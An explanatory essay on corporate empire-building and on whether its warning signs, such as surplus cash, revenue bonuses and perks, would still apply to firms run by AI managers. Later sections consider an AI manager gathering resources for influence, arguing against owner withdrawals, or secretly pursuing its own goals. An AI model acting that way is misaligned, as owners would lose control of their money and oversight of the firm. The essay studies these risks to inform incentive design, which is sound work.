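# Which warning signs of corporate empire-building depend on human managers' motives, and which would hold in AI-run firms

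## What empire-building is and why an AI manager raises a new question

In corporate finance, empire-building means enlarging a firm, or keeping resources inside it, beyond the point that serves its owners. Economists treat it as one result of a conflict of interest between the owners and managers of large companies. Investors look for signs of it such as idle cash, low dividends and acquisitions in unrelated industries. The usual explanations of those signs rest on facts about human managers, whose pay rises with the size of the firm and who enjoy prestige, want to keep their jobs and overrate their own judgement. Some businesses now have an AI system in charge of daily management, and it is not obvious which of the signs still indicate empire-building in those firms.

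DASA, a loss-making maker of telephone equipment, shows empire-building on a small scale. In 1984 it collected about $8 million, after fees and taxes, from a lawsuit against the telephone company AT&T. That was several times the value of everything DASA owned. The suit concerned products it no longer made, so the money created no new opportunities in its own business. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) traced the money in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* DASA bought oil wells and a credit-collection business, paid no extra dividend and bought back no shares. Within two years it had disposed of two of its three new businesses. Before filing the suit, it had promised its chief executive 2.5% of the award, but it eventually paid a bonus worth 6.8%.

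DASA was one of eleven firms that Blanchard and colleagues picked because a lawsuit had brought them cash without improving their prospects. The median firm did not raise its dividend, and gave its top three executives extra cash pay equal to 16% of the award. The oil company Pennzoil, which netted $2.31 billion from its rival Texaco, was $2–4 billion worse off after three years than if it had banked the money it invested.

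Managers who spend a windfall may be serving the owners well. Outside investors know less about the firm's projects and may hold back money, so the windfall may be paying for good projects that had been waiting. Blanchard and colleagues thought this explanation fit their sample poorly, because the median firm had a market value of about half the book value of its assets, which suggests few good projects. They also conceded that eleven firms are too few to settle the question.

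### Jensen's argument about free cash flow

The owners are the people the firm is supposed to benefit, who in a public company are its shareholders. The manager is whoever makes decisions for them, human or AI. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) called the costs of this arrangement "agency costs". These are the expense of monitoring the manager, what the manager spends to reassure the owners, and the loss that remains despite both. A private benefit is something the manager gets from running a larger firm and does not share with the owners.

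Whether an expansion serves the owners depends on its net present value, which is what the investment is worth to them today after subtracting its cost. For an investment that costs C now and returns cash flows F₁, F₂ and so on in later years,

NPV = −C + F₁/(1 + r) + F₂/(1 + r)² + …

where r is the return the owners could get elsewhere at the same risk. Take a project that costs $100 million and returns $105 million a year later, when the owners could earn 10% elsewhere. Its net present value is −100 + 105/1.10, or about −$4.5 million. The accounts show a profit and the firm has grown, yet the owners would have done better with the cash.

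Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project with positive net present value. Financial data services use the term more loosely, for operating cash minus capital spending, so a firm that spends all its money on bad projects has no free cash flow by their measure but plenty by Jensen's. Free cash flow in Jensen's sense has, by definition, no good use for the owners inside the firm, which raises the question of why managers keep it.

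Jensen argued that payouts to shareholders shrink the resources managers control. They also make it more likely that the next large project will need outside money, which brings close scrutiny from investors. Growth increases those resources, and Jensen cited evidence that executives' pay rises with sales. Firms that reward middle managers with promotion also need new posts for them, which biases the whole organisation toward growth.

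Free cash flow builds up in activities where returns are unusually high and competition is weakest, so a wasteful firm there is less likely to lose business to cheaper rivals. A broadcaster with one of a limited number of licences is an example. The owners of such a firm have to rely on the board and the threat of a takeover, and where both are weak, the money goes into growth. Jensen's remedy was debt, because a manager can cut a promised dividend, but missing an interest payment may put the firm in bankruptcy court.

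Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, then consumption fell, which left the industry with high profits and too much capacity. The ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. The industry kept exploring heavily, although the estimates he reported valued its finds at between less than 60 cents and 90 cents per dollar spent. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, Exxon bought the manufacturer Reliance Electric, and others bought mining companies. Oil companies' share prices fell when they announced more exploration, whereas industrial firms' share prices generally rose when they announced more investment.

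Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency theory the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. But Jensen himself attributed part of the oil companies' losses to bad luck in the minerals market and to managers' ignorance of other industries, neither of which requires a desire to build an empire. Stulz adds that acquisitions generally create wealth when the acquired company's gains are counted along with any losses to the buyer, so an acquisition alone is weak evidence of empire-building.

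### The usual warning signs

Two kinds of evidence can point to empire-building. Condition signs describe the manager's situation and so give a reason to expect it. Conduct signs describe what the firm does.

| Warning sign | Kind | Why it raises suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Pay linked to size | Condition | The manager earns more from a larger firm even if the owners do not |
| Perks | Condition | The owners pay for jets and grand offices that only the manager enjoys |
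| Takeover defences | Condition | Outsiders cannot easily buy the firm and replace the manager |
| Unrelated acquisitions | Conduct | The firm buys companies in trades its managers do not know |
| Diversification | Conduct | The firm enters new lines of business that owners could have invested in for themselves |
| Surplus cash | Conduct | The firm holds more money than its operations and good projects need |
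| Low payouts | Conduct | Dividends and share repurchases stay small after good projects have run out |
| Reinvestment at poor returns | Conduct | New spending earns less than the owners could get elsewhere at the same risk |
| Vague disclosure | Conduct | Owners cannot tell from the accounts which divisions earn their keep |

The two kinds overlap somewhat. A takeover defence that the law provides is part of the manager's situation, but adopting a new one is an action. Several firms in the windfall sample spent part of the money buying out large outside shareholders who might have challenged the management.

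None of these signs is proof. A faithful manager, meaning one who does what the owners would want if they knew what the manager knows, may also hold a lot of cash, for instance because a recession is coming. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign appears under a self-serving manager than under a faithful one:

likelihood ratio = P(sign | self-serving manager) / P(sign | faithful manager)

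Suppose 60% of self-serving managers hoard cash and 20% of faithful ones do. The ratio of the two rates is 3. An observer who put the odds that a manager was self-serving at one to four should raise them to three to four after seeing the hoard. A sign with a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

Putting an AI in charge could change the numerator or the denominator of that fraction. The condition signs seem the most vulnerable, since an AI has no salary that could rise with sales. But an AI manager has a score, the measure that its developers or owners train or instruct it to raise, and many possible scores rise with the firm's size.

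### What counts as an AI-run firm

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems, rather than people, make most decisions on spending, investment and strategy, whoever owns it. AI control comes in degrees. If a system only advises, people still run the firm. A system with more authority decides small matters alone and asks people about large ones. With still more, it may set prices, budgets and strategy while people sign the legal papers. At the extreme, it controls the bank account and can spend without anyone's consent.

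In *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, written for the Boston Consulting Group, Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues (2025) describe a firm with an AI chief executive and no human employees. In October 2025 they wrote that no true example existed. They also noted that no jurisdiction recognised AI systems as legal persons, so they expected human founders to set such a firm's mission and carry its legal duties.

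In July 2026, the start-up Skyfall AI planned to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). People would sign the acquisition documents, set up the banking and file the taxes. The aim was to double revenue within six months.

On 9 November 2026 Skyfall AI announced that it had acquired three businesses and that its AI, named Steve, was running them. Steve had managed two for over two months and the third for a week. Monthly revenue at one had grown 2.3 times over the last quarter, and another had stabilised after five years of decline. These early figures come from the company that sells the system, and they cover revenue, not profit. Some of the growth may also predate Steve's management, since a quarter is three months.

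Steve's authority depends on the owner's rules. Software checks each proposed action against these rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. Skyfall describes the businesses as running autonomously but leaves goals and "business-critical decisions" to a human owner, so the businesses may be closer to partly than fully autonomous.

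The July target of doubling revenue matters more for empire-building than the permissions do, because it is a goal about size. A manager can reach it by spending more on advertising than the new customers will ever bring in. Skyfall says that Steve can estimate a campaign's sales and cost before spending, which would guard against this if the cost estimates affect its decisions.

### Two opposed expectations

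Advocates of autonomous companies expect empire-building to disappear along with the human manager. *The Agency Cost Collapse*, an unsigned commentary from the Institute for Autonomous Companies, makes this claim most plainly, saying that an AI agent "does not empire-build". It argues that an agent has no promotion to seek and no friends among the suppliers, that it carries out its objectives as specified, and that the owners can audit everything it did. In this account, the only remaining gap is between specification and implementation, which the commentary treats as a software problem. The commentary puts the agency costs of large firms at 20–40% of operating costs without citing a source, and it concedes that software has its own failure modes.

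The part about careers and friendships is plausible, but the phrase "as specified" is the weak point. An owner who tells an AI to raise revenue has specified a larger firm, and a system that obeys perfectly will build one whether or not the growth is profitable.

Lukic and colleagues make a related claim, that an AI-only firm could overcome the principal-agent problem (conflicts such as the one between owners and managers) because an AI chief executive's decisions could spread through the firm "with perfect alignment and zero resistance". But that claim is about whether subordinates obey the chief executive. Empire-building is mostly a problem between the chief executive and the owners, and perfect obedience would make a chief executive with the wrong aim more effective. Obedience isn't automatic either. Skyfall reports that during a website update, its growth and engineering agents kept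 handing the job back to each other until Steve changed the procedure.

Others expect the reverse. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in an essay, quoted in Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), that "a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking behavior". One of his examples is an automated corporation that may "just take the money and run". The underlying idea is instrumental accumulation, in which a system gathers resources because they help with almost any further goal, rather than for their own sake. On this view, an AI manager without a career or an ego would lack some of the reasons to expand but still have the most general one.

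That reason may also apply to human-run firms. Jensen cites a study of twelve large companies by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that their managers were maximising "corporate wealth", meaning the purchasing power at management's disposal, rather than the firm's value to its owners.

### Whether agency theory carries over to AI

Hanson, an economist, quoted Christiano and disagreed with him. Agency rents are the surplus an agent can earn because the principal (the person it works for) cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson read Christiano as predicting that these rents would become ruinous as AI grew more capable, and he found no support for this in the large literature on agency. That literature links trouble to hidden actions, noisy results and agents who coordinate with one another. It does not find that smarter agents are worse, other things equal, and its models typically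 assume perfectly rational agents yet still produce only modest losses. Hanson asked whether a twelve-year-old monarch would really do better with stupid advisers. He thought the burden of proof was on those who say AI is different.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the literature, consulted economists who work on it, and concluded that it is of little help in judging AI risk either way. They searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so the agent can't surprise the principal with a harmful one. Most assume that courts will enforce contracts, and results change sharply with small changes in the set-up. Stuart Armstrong had already raised the enforcement problem in *And the AI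 would have got away with it too, if*, where he argued that Hanson's case depends on institutions being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position.

Hanson replied in the comments that any theory in any field can be criticized for unproven assumptions. That is fair, but the objection here is more specific: the theory leaves out the case of a clever agent with a less clever principal. After a reader, Wei Dai, questioned Carlier and Davidson's claim that AI agents will collect rents, they weakened it to "could", because competition among easily copied systems might drive rents down.

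Carlier and Davidson's most useful point for companies is about what agents do with their rents, which agency models do not cover. Christiano told them that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AI systems save up and later use to gain influence. A human manager takes the surplus home as salary or enjoys it as a perk. They observe that a system switched off after each task has trouble carrying anything forward. However, an AI that runs a firm continuously can still use the resources it kept in the firm the day before.

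Other researchers have applied economic theory to AI directly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared the goals that designers give an AI to a contract that fails to cover every contingency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the agency framework to AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals.

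Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, are more cautious. They decline to relabel the human manager in existing models as an AI because, although AI agents optimise like the agents in economics textbooks, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Designers cannot write down everything they want or see what the system has learned. Some experiments find that language models choose as if they had consistent preferences, but whether those preferences are stable is disputed. Hadfield and Koh concede that designers might be able to remove the urge to shirk, but add that the opacity of these systems could make them harder to control.

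Hadfield and Koh also raise a difficulty with treating size as a warning sign. Economists have long explained the limits on firms' growth by the cost of coordinating people, who communicate slowly and dislike work. Hadfield and Koh think these obstacles apply to humans but not to AI. They cite a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones that span many industries. If that is right, a faithful AI manager might buy companies in unrelated industries because it can run them cheaply, and from outside its purchases could look much like Mobil's and Exxon's.

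## Pay that rises with firm size, and the scores that AI managers are given

Pay is the most tangible thing a manager can gain from running a larger firm, and the easiest to measure. As a rule of thumb, executive pay grows with roughly the 0.3 power of firm size. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, called this regularity Roberts's law, after the author of a 1956 study, and wrote it as

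pay = k × (firm size)^κ, with κ ≈ 1/3

where k is a constant. The exponent κ is an elasticity, which means that pay rises by about κ% when the firm is 1% larger. With an exponent of 0.3, a firm twice the size pays its chief executive about 23% more, and a firm ten times the size pays about double.

Gabaix and Landier estimated the exponent at 0.37 for the thousand largest American firms between 1992 and 2004, or 0.26 when they compared each firm only with itself over time. In *Executive Compensation* (2017), Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter estimated it at about 0.45 for a sample of 1,500 firms up to 2014, or 0.30 when they compared each chief executive only with himself or herself.

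Suppose a chief executive earns $10 million a year and owns 0.3% of the firm. An acquisition enlarges the firm by half but destroys $200 million of the shareholders' wealth. For the executive,

loss on shares = 0.003 × $200m = $0.6m, once

gain in pay = $10m × (1.5^0.3 − 1) ≈ $1.3m, every year

The extra pay covers the loss in under six months. Over five years it comes to about $6.5 million before tax, so the executive would lose money on the deal only if they owned more than 3% of the firm.

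The second line is the weak step because it assumes that someone who enlarges a firm will then earn what the head of a firm that size already earns. Edmans and colleagues stress that their figures are correlations, not causal effects, so the size of the gain depends on what happens to pay after an executive expands a firm.

### Whether expansion raises pay

A firm can grow because its shares have done well, and owners may be glad to pay managers for that. Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005) tried to separate this kind of growth from other kinds in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*. They studied about 500 American chief executives in each year from 1997 to 2002, all of whom had held the job for at least three years. They split the growth of each firm's market value into the return on its shares and the increase in the number of shares. The number rises when a firm issues shares to buy another company,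 raise money or pay staff, and falls when it buys shares back. Issuing shares makes the firm bigger without necessarily making existing shareholders richer.

For a given return to shareholders, chief executives in the top quarter for growth in the number of shares earned on average 38% more than those in the bottom quarter. For growth in sales per share, the gap was 22%. Firms that expand might be firms that always pay well, so Bebchuk and Grinstein also looked at the change in pay within each firm. Growth in the number of shares still went with larger pay rises in five of the six years.

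They found no matching penalty for shrinking. They also split shareholders' returns into price gains and dividends, and only the price gains reliably predicted higher pay. Dividends had no significant relationship with pay in 28 of 34 regressions, a positive one in three, and a negative one in three. A dollar of dividends is worth as much to the owners as a dollar of price gains, but on this evidence executives can expect a reward only for the price gains. That fits Jensen's worry that managers have too little reason to pay out free cash flow.

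Acquisitions are the most visible form of expansion. Grinstein and Hribar (2004), in *CEO compensation and incentives*, studied the bonuses that boards gave chief executives for completing them. According to a student thesis by Stam, they found that 39% of acquiring firms gave such a bonus. The bonuses rose with measures of effort, but not with how well the deal turned out. Executives with more power over their boards got significantly larger bonuses. They also did larger deals relative to the size of their firms, and investors reacted worse when those deals were announced.

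Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, looked beyond bonuses to executives' total wealth from the firm, including existing shares and options, a year before and a year after each of 370 mergers between 1993 and 2000. Some acquirers' shares lagged the market by roughly 52%, according to the University of Washington's *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance* (2007). Three-quarters of the chief executives at these firms still became richer, because new grants of stock and options more than replaced what they had lost. Where boards were stronger, executives' pay still suffered after a bad merger.

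Harford and Li found no such reward for major capital expenditure. If they are right, pay gives executives a reason to buy companies but not to build factories, and it can't explain the oil industry's excessive exploration.

### Evidence on the other side

Avery, Chevalier and Schaefer (1998), in *Why Do Managers Undertake Acquisitions?*, followed chief executives who made acquisitions worth more than $25 million between 1986 and 1988. Their salaries and bonuses grew no faster than those of other executives, whether the deals had gained or lost money for shareholders. The acquirers did get more seats on other companies' boards, which suggested to the researchers that the reward was prestige.

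The study had no data on stock or options. Chicago Booth's *Building an Empire*, an account of the research, treats this as a minor gap, because an executive who holds shares loses along with the other shareholders. That is true of shares the executive already owns, but it leaves out new grants, which Harford and Li found were the source of executives' gains. Options also became more important between the two periods, so both studies could be right about their own decade. At the largest American firms, options rose from 19% of chief executives' pay in 1992 to 49% in 2000, by Edmans and colleagues' figures.

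A later study is harder to reconcile with the worked deal. Bargeron and Denis (2021), in *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes*, examined deals worth at least 5% of the acquirer's market value. From 1993 to 2005, CEOs' total pay rose by 8.4 percentage points more in years with an acquisition than in years without one, but from 2006 to 2018 there was no significant difference. The earlier increases came from deals paid for entirely in the acquirer's shares, which fell from 23% of acquisitions to 6%.

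Bargeron and Denis also offer an innocent explanation for those increases. Shareholders who accept an acquirer's shares as payment may worry that the shares are overpriced. Tying more of the chief executive's pay to those shares makes the offer more credible, but the executive wants higher pay in return for the added risk. Consistent with this explanation, the increases were larger at riskier acquirers and were not associated with weak governance. It may also explain much of Harford and Li's result, since 73% of the deals in their sample were stock deals.

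Gabaix and Landier doubt that firm size causes higher pay at all. In their model, firms compete to hire managers, and a slightly better manager is worth more to a larger firm because the improvement applies to a larger business. The largest firm therefore outbids the others for the best manager. By their calibration, replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns over 500% more. Pay in the model depends on talent as the market perceives it. An acquisition doesn't make an executive more talented, so the raise in the worked deal would be zero instead of $1.3 million.

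The model has some success with the general level of pay. With their preferred numbers it becomes

pay = D × (size of a typical large firm)^(2/3) × (size of own firm)^(1/3)

where D is a constant. At any one time, a firm twice as large as another pays only 26% more, but if every firm doubles in size, pay doubles. The market value of large American companies and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size* (2014), Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat checked the years around the financial crisis. Average firm value fell 17% between 2007 and 2009 and pay fell 28%, and over the next two years they rose 19% and 22%.

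These figures are weaker evidence about an executive who enlarges one firm. If talent alone set pay, issuing new shares should not raise it once shareholders' returns are held constant, but Bebchuk and Grinstein found that issuing shares was associated with considerably higher pay. The model could still fit their result if boards take expansion as a sign of talent, but then an executive who wants a raise has a reason to expand.

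The correlation between pay and firm size is well established, but there is much weaker evidence that acquisitions typically raise pay, particularly since 2005. The $1.3 million is what an executive would gain if pay fully caught up with the firm's new size, and the true average gain may be far smaller.

### Bonuses with a revenue target

The evidence is better where an executive's contract explicitly ties pay to firm size. In *Growth-promoting Bonuses and Mergers and Acquisitions*, Bakke, Kronlund and colleagues (2025) found that a third of top American executives have a bonus that depends on the size of the firm, and 96% of these bonuses measure size by revenue. Their data cover about 1,200 large firms and 5,000 deals from 2007 to 2017. In a given year, 21% of firms made an acquisition. The probability of an acquisition was 4.4 percentage points higher where all the top executives had such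 bonuses, a relative increase of 20–25%.

Boards that want growth might both offer these bonuses and approve more deals, so Bakke and colleagues looked for something that changed the incentive but not the board. When the dollar falls, an exporter's foreign sales convert into more dollars, and its executives get closer to a revenue target without doing anything. In years when the dollar fell by at least 5%, exporters with growth bonuses cut back on acquisitions compared with both exporters without the bonuses and non-exporters with them. A board's general taste for growth doesn't easily explain that pattern.

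The deals were poor for shareholders. The acquirers' shares fell by 0.21% on average around the announcement, while those of acquirers without growth bonuses rose by 0.64%. The buyers chose companies that added less when combined with their own, but they do not seem to have overpaid. Executives gained about $212,000 in bonus per grant and lost about $18,000 on their shares, the same pattern as in the worked deal but on a smaller scale and with measured numbers.

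The extra deals were mostly small, below 2% of the acquirer's size. Bargeron and Denis excluded deals below 5%, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Small deals also fit the bonus contracts, which usually set targets for growth in the low to middle single digits. A typical bonus starts at a threshold, rises to a maximum and then stays flat, so an executive has no reason to buy a huge company to close a gap of 2%. Bakke and colleagues found no increase in very large deals.

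Boards could remove the incentive by not counting acquired sales toward bonuses, but fewer than 3% of the contracts did so. Boards without growth bonuses were more likely to introduce them after a successful acquisition, but boards with them were no more likely to drop them after a bad one. Revenue bonuses also have legitimate uses, such as countering a manager's reluctance to invest for the long term.

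### What replaces pay

For an AI manager, a score can take the place of the revenue bonus. Training reinforces whatever actions raise the score, while an instruction from the owner leaves the system to interpret the words. In *Project Vend*, an Anthropic trial in which its model Claude ran a small shop, Claude's written task was to "generate profits". As Hadfield and Koh warned, neither training nor instruction guarantees that the system will pursue exactly the chosen measure. We can still work out what a manager would do if it pursued that measure exactly.

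A manager scored on revenue can raise the score by spending past the point where profit is highest. Suppose an online shop's only cost is advertising, and its sales in thousands of dollars are 20 times the square root of its advertising spending in thousands. Spending $100,000 brings in $200,000, for a profit of $100,000, the most the shop can earn. Spending $400,000 brings in $400,000 and no profit. A manager scored on revenue prefers the second plan, and would spend even more if the shop had reserves to cover the losses, because the score doesn't include costs. Buying another company would also raise the score by adding its sales, whatever the price.

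Such a manager also lacks two restraints that human executives have. It owns no shares, so it has no equivalent of the $0.6 million loss in the worked deal. And if it must simply maximise a score, that score never levels off, so very large deals would raise it as well as small ones. A fixed target, like Skyfall AI's plan to double revenue in six months, is closer to the human bonus, since the incentive fades once the manager is sure to meet the target.

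Tests of AI managers often score them on closing cash, the money in the firm's account on some final date. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated vending business scored on its money balance at the end of the year. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), Chen, Narasimhan and Liu put an AI in charge of a simulated software company with $1 million and graded it on the company's cash after 500 days. Both are tests, but a developer could train a model on the same measure.

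Let C₀ be the opening cash. In each year t the firm takes in revenue Rₜ, spends Xₜ on costs and investment, and pays Dₜ to its owners. With no outside funding, closing cash after T years is

C_T = C₀ + Σ(Rₜ − Xₜ − Dₜ)

Payouts enter the score with a minus sign, so a dollar paid to the owners lowers it by a dollar, or by (1 + i)^(T−t) if the firm could have earned a return i on that dollar. A payout before the end can raise the score only if it brings money back in, for instance by encouraging investors to contribute more. The manager therefore keeps everything it can, even though it has no desire for wealth and no plan for the money.

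This can cost the owners money. Suppose the firm has $1 million to spare five years before the final date. Its best remaining project returns 6% a year, and the owners could get 10% elsewhere at the same risk. Investing the money in the project adds $1.34 million to closing cash. Paying it out adds nothing to closing cash, even though the owners could have turned it into $1.61 million. Moving the final date doesn't help, and neither does measuring cash every quarter, because a payout the day after one measurement lowers the next.

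Near a fixed end date, the same closing-cash score discourages spending that pays off only after that date, such as research, repairs and training. Borrowing the day before raises the score unless debts are subtracted. A manager scored this way could look like an empire-builder for most of the period and like an asset-stripper at the end.

Profit is a better score than revenue because it counts costs, so the shop's manager would stop at $100,000 of advertising. But a dividend is not a cost, so paying one reduces profit only by what the money would have earned. That is a smaller penalty than under closing cash, but a manager scored on profit still gains by keeping money for any project with a positive return. The $100 million project in the earlier example would still add $5 million to profit, despite its negative net present value. Charging the manager the owners' 10% for the capital it uses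 turns that gain into a $5 million loss and removes the incentive to invest in it.

Suppose the manager is scored on cash paid out to owners, discounted at their return r. A dollar kept in the firm for another year at return i adds (1 + i)/(1 + r) dollars to the score, which is more than a dollar only if i is greater than r. The manager therefore invests when the firm can beat the owners' alternatives and pays out when it can't, which is what Jensen wanted from managers. Over a fixed period, however, this score encourages the opposite of empire-building. Anything still in the firm at the end counts for nothing, so the manager does best by selling the equipment, borrowing as much as it can and paying out the proceeds. To prevent that, someone has to estimate what the business is worth on the last day and add it to the score. The score must also subtract any money the owners put in, or the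 manager could ask them for cash and hand it straight back.

| Score | When spending another dollar raises it | Effect of paying the owners a dollar early | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | It brings in any sales at all | Leaves less to spend on sales | Growth at a loss |
| Closing cash | More than a dollar comes back before the end | Lowers it by the dollar and its future earnings | Hoarding, then neglect of the long term |
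| Profit | More than a dollar comes back | Lowers it by the future earnings only | Reinvestment at poor returns |
| Cash paid out | More than a dollar plus the owners' required return comes back and goes to them | Raises it, unless the firm had a better use for the money | Stripping the firm before a fixed end |

A score based on the firm's total value has a different flaw. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) graded AI finance chiefs on the final valuation of a simulated company, as long as its cash never fell below zero. The AI could raise money by borrowing or selling shares, but it could not return money to investors. If a valuation covers the whole firm and not each existing share, selling new shares raises it simply because cash comes in. Bebchuk and Grinstein found a similar link in human pay, with chief executives tending to earn more when their firm's number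 of shares grew.

The actions that Chen and colleagues list for their software company do not include a payout either. Keeping all the cash is therefore the correct strategy in that test and is not evidence of a flaw in the model. It would be a problem if a developer trained a manager this way and then put it in charge of a real firm, because the manager would have had long practice at accumulating cash and none at paying it out.

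How much this matters depends on who controls the payouts. If the owner can withdraw money at will, scoring the AI on cash can't make it hoard the money, though it may give the AI a reason to argue against withdrawals or commit the money before the owner asks. Even a model told to raise cash may recommend a dividend if it understands why its owner wants the cash.

### People who gain from an AI-run firm's size

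Replacing the chief executive with an AI does not remove everyone whose income rises with the size of the firm. Founders can be among those who remain, depending on how much they own. A founder who owns 20% of the firm in the worked deal would lose $40 million and should oppose the deal. A founder who has sold most of their shares, or who hopes to raise money at a price based on revenue growth, may support it.

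A platform that hosts AI-run shops may charge a percentage of sales. At 3%, it would collect $6,000 from the shop that spends $100,000 on advertising and $12,000 from the one that spends $400,000 and makes no profit. The company that supplies the AI model may charge by use, so it earns more when the system does more work, even if the work isn't useful. A supplier that charged by use would have billed for every round when two of Skyfall's agents kept passing a job back and forth.

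A fee for an AI manager that rises with firm size is weak evidence of a problem, because a larger firm uses more computing power, which has to be paid for. Gabaix and Landier's explanation for human managers' pay, that large firms bid more for scarce talent, hardly applies to a model that can run in many copies at once. The fee is more worrying when the company that collects it also chooses the AI's score or writes its default instructions.

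Local government in New Zealand is comparable. In *Are Bureaucrats Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, Boyle and Rademaker (2016) studied the chief executives of 69 city and district councils, whose performance cannot be judged by a share price. Between 2006 and 2010, chief executives were paid more where the council collected more revenue per resident, and the link came entirely from revenue spent on additional staff. Boyle and Rademaker could not rule out that the larger staffs provided better services. Elected councillors approve each budget, but they mostly work from a draft written by the chief executive's staff. The owner of an AI-run firm who accepts a supplier's default settings is in much the same position as the councillors.

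## Prestige, perks and the enjoyment of running something large

New Zealand's councils paid their chief executives more for larger staffs, but a manager may want a large staff even without a raise. Three economists built theories of the firm on the idea that managers value size for its own sake. William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers maximise sales as long as profit satisfies shareholders. If the owners of the online shop described earlier insisted on a profit of at least $50,000, Baumol's manager would spend about $291,000 on advertising, nearly three times the most profitable amount.

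Robin Marris's 1964 theory replaced sales with growth as the manager's goal. Growth that sacrifices too much profit lowers the share price and invites a takeover, so the manager expands as fast as possible without too much risk of one. Oliver Williamson, in the same year, paid more attention to what managers spend money on. In his theory, managers enjoy large staffs, perks and money they can invest as they please, so they can waste the owners' money even in a firm that isn't growing.

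### How a taste for size changes investment

A simple formula captures what these theories have in common. Let N(I) be the net present value of investing an amount I, and let b be the private benefit that the manager gets from each dollar invested. The manager chooses I to maximise

N(I) + b·I

The owners want investment to stop when another dollar would add nothing to N. The manager keeps investing until another dollar would reduce N by b, because up to that point the private benefit outweighs the loss.

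Take a firm where, in millions of dollars,

N(I) = 0.4I − 0.001I²

Each extra dollar then adds 0.4 − 0.002I to net present value. This falls to zero at an investment of $200 million, which is worth $40 million to the owners. A manager with b = 0.1 keeps investing up to $250 million, where the last dollar loses ten cents. The investment is then worth $37.5 million to the owners, $2.5 million less than at $200 million.

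The loss is small because the first dollars invested beyond $200 million almost break even, but it grows with the square of b. A manager with b = 0.2 would invest $300 million and cost the owners $10 million. A mild taste for size therefore costs the owners little and is hard to detect.

Even a slight private benefit can produce a sizeable b, since the manager bears so little of the owners' loss. Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Empire-Builders and Shirkers*, modelled a manager who receives a share α of the firm's profit and enjoys B dollars' worth of benefit per dollar invested. Such a manager behaves as if

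b = B/α

For a manager with a 1% stake, a benefit worth a tenth of a cent per dollar is enough to make b equal to 0.1. Going from $200 million to $250 million gives this manager enjoyment worth $50,000 and reduces their share of the profit by $25,000.

Pay that rises with size is one component of b, and prestige and perks may be others. But a benefit affects investment only if it grows with investment. If a chief executive would have the same jet whether the firm invested $200 million or $250 million, the jet is no reason to prefer the larger investment.

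### Jets and other perks

Personal use of company aircraft is the most expensive perk that large American firms disclose. Yermack (2004), in *Flights of Fancy*, studied 237 of these firms from 1993 to 2002. The annual share of firms disclosing this perk rose from 9% to over 30%. The average disclosed cost was about $65,000 a year, enough for roughly 26 hours of flying.

The shares of firms that disclosed the perk lagged the market by more than 4% a year, far more than the flights could have cost. Share prices also fell by an average of 1.1% around the first disclosure, which was worth about $75 million at the median firm, though this fall just missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Yermack noted that a top-of-the-range jet costs $35 million or more before fuel and crew, so investors may have been reacting to the whole aviation budget. He also suggested that chief executives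 who take large perks may tolerate waste elsewhere, and found some support for this. However, a firm can be wasteful without being too large, so his results are better evidence of slack than of expansion.

Yermack also tested what determines how much a chief executive flies. Jensen and Meckling had predicted that managers with larger stakes would take fewer perks because they bear more of the cost, but Yermack found no such relationship. Boards also didn't noticeably cut the other pay of heavy users, which fell by about eight cents for every extra $1,000 of flights. The best predictor was whether the chief executive belonged to a golf club far from headquarters. If other private benefits also depend on personal taste, an investor can't work out a human manager's b from the employment contract.

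Owning a jet is weaker evidence still, because firms also use jets for work. Marginal Revolution's *Are corporate jets a waste of money?* (2017) quotes a study that found business flights improved firms' performance. Visits to plants and subsidiaries added value at firms whose managers needed information that was hard to convey from a distance.

Nobody can observe private benefits directly across thousands of firms, so some economists infer them. They build a model of a firm whose manager has several selfish motives, then adjust the strength of each motive until the simulated firms resemble real ones. Nikolov and Whited (2014), in *Agency Conflicts and Cash*, did this for perks, pay based on size, and low managerial ownership. They found that perks had a critical effect on how much cash firms hold, that pay based on size mattered less, and that low managerial ownership was a key factor in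 the long rise in corporate cash. They also estimated higher perks at firms where institutions and other large shareholders owned less. In a model like this, "perks" means whatever amount of diversion best fits the data, which may include things that no firm would list as a perk.

In *Agency Conflicts and Investment*, Elkamhi, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to investment. They estimated that conflicts between managers and shareholders lead the average firm to invest 7.8% more than it otherwise would and reduce its value by about 2.1%. But the overinvestment came from pay linked to firm size. Taking private benefits had the opposite effect in their model, because a manager who skims from profits wants less of them spent on interest and so delays projects that require borrowing. The model assumes that every project requires borrowing, which excludes the cash-rich firms that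 worried Jensen. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat perks and expansion as signs of the same motive.

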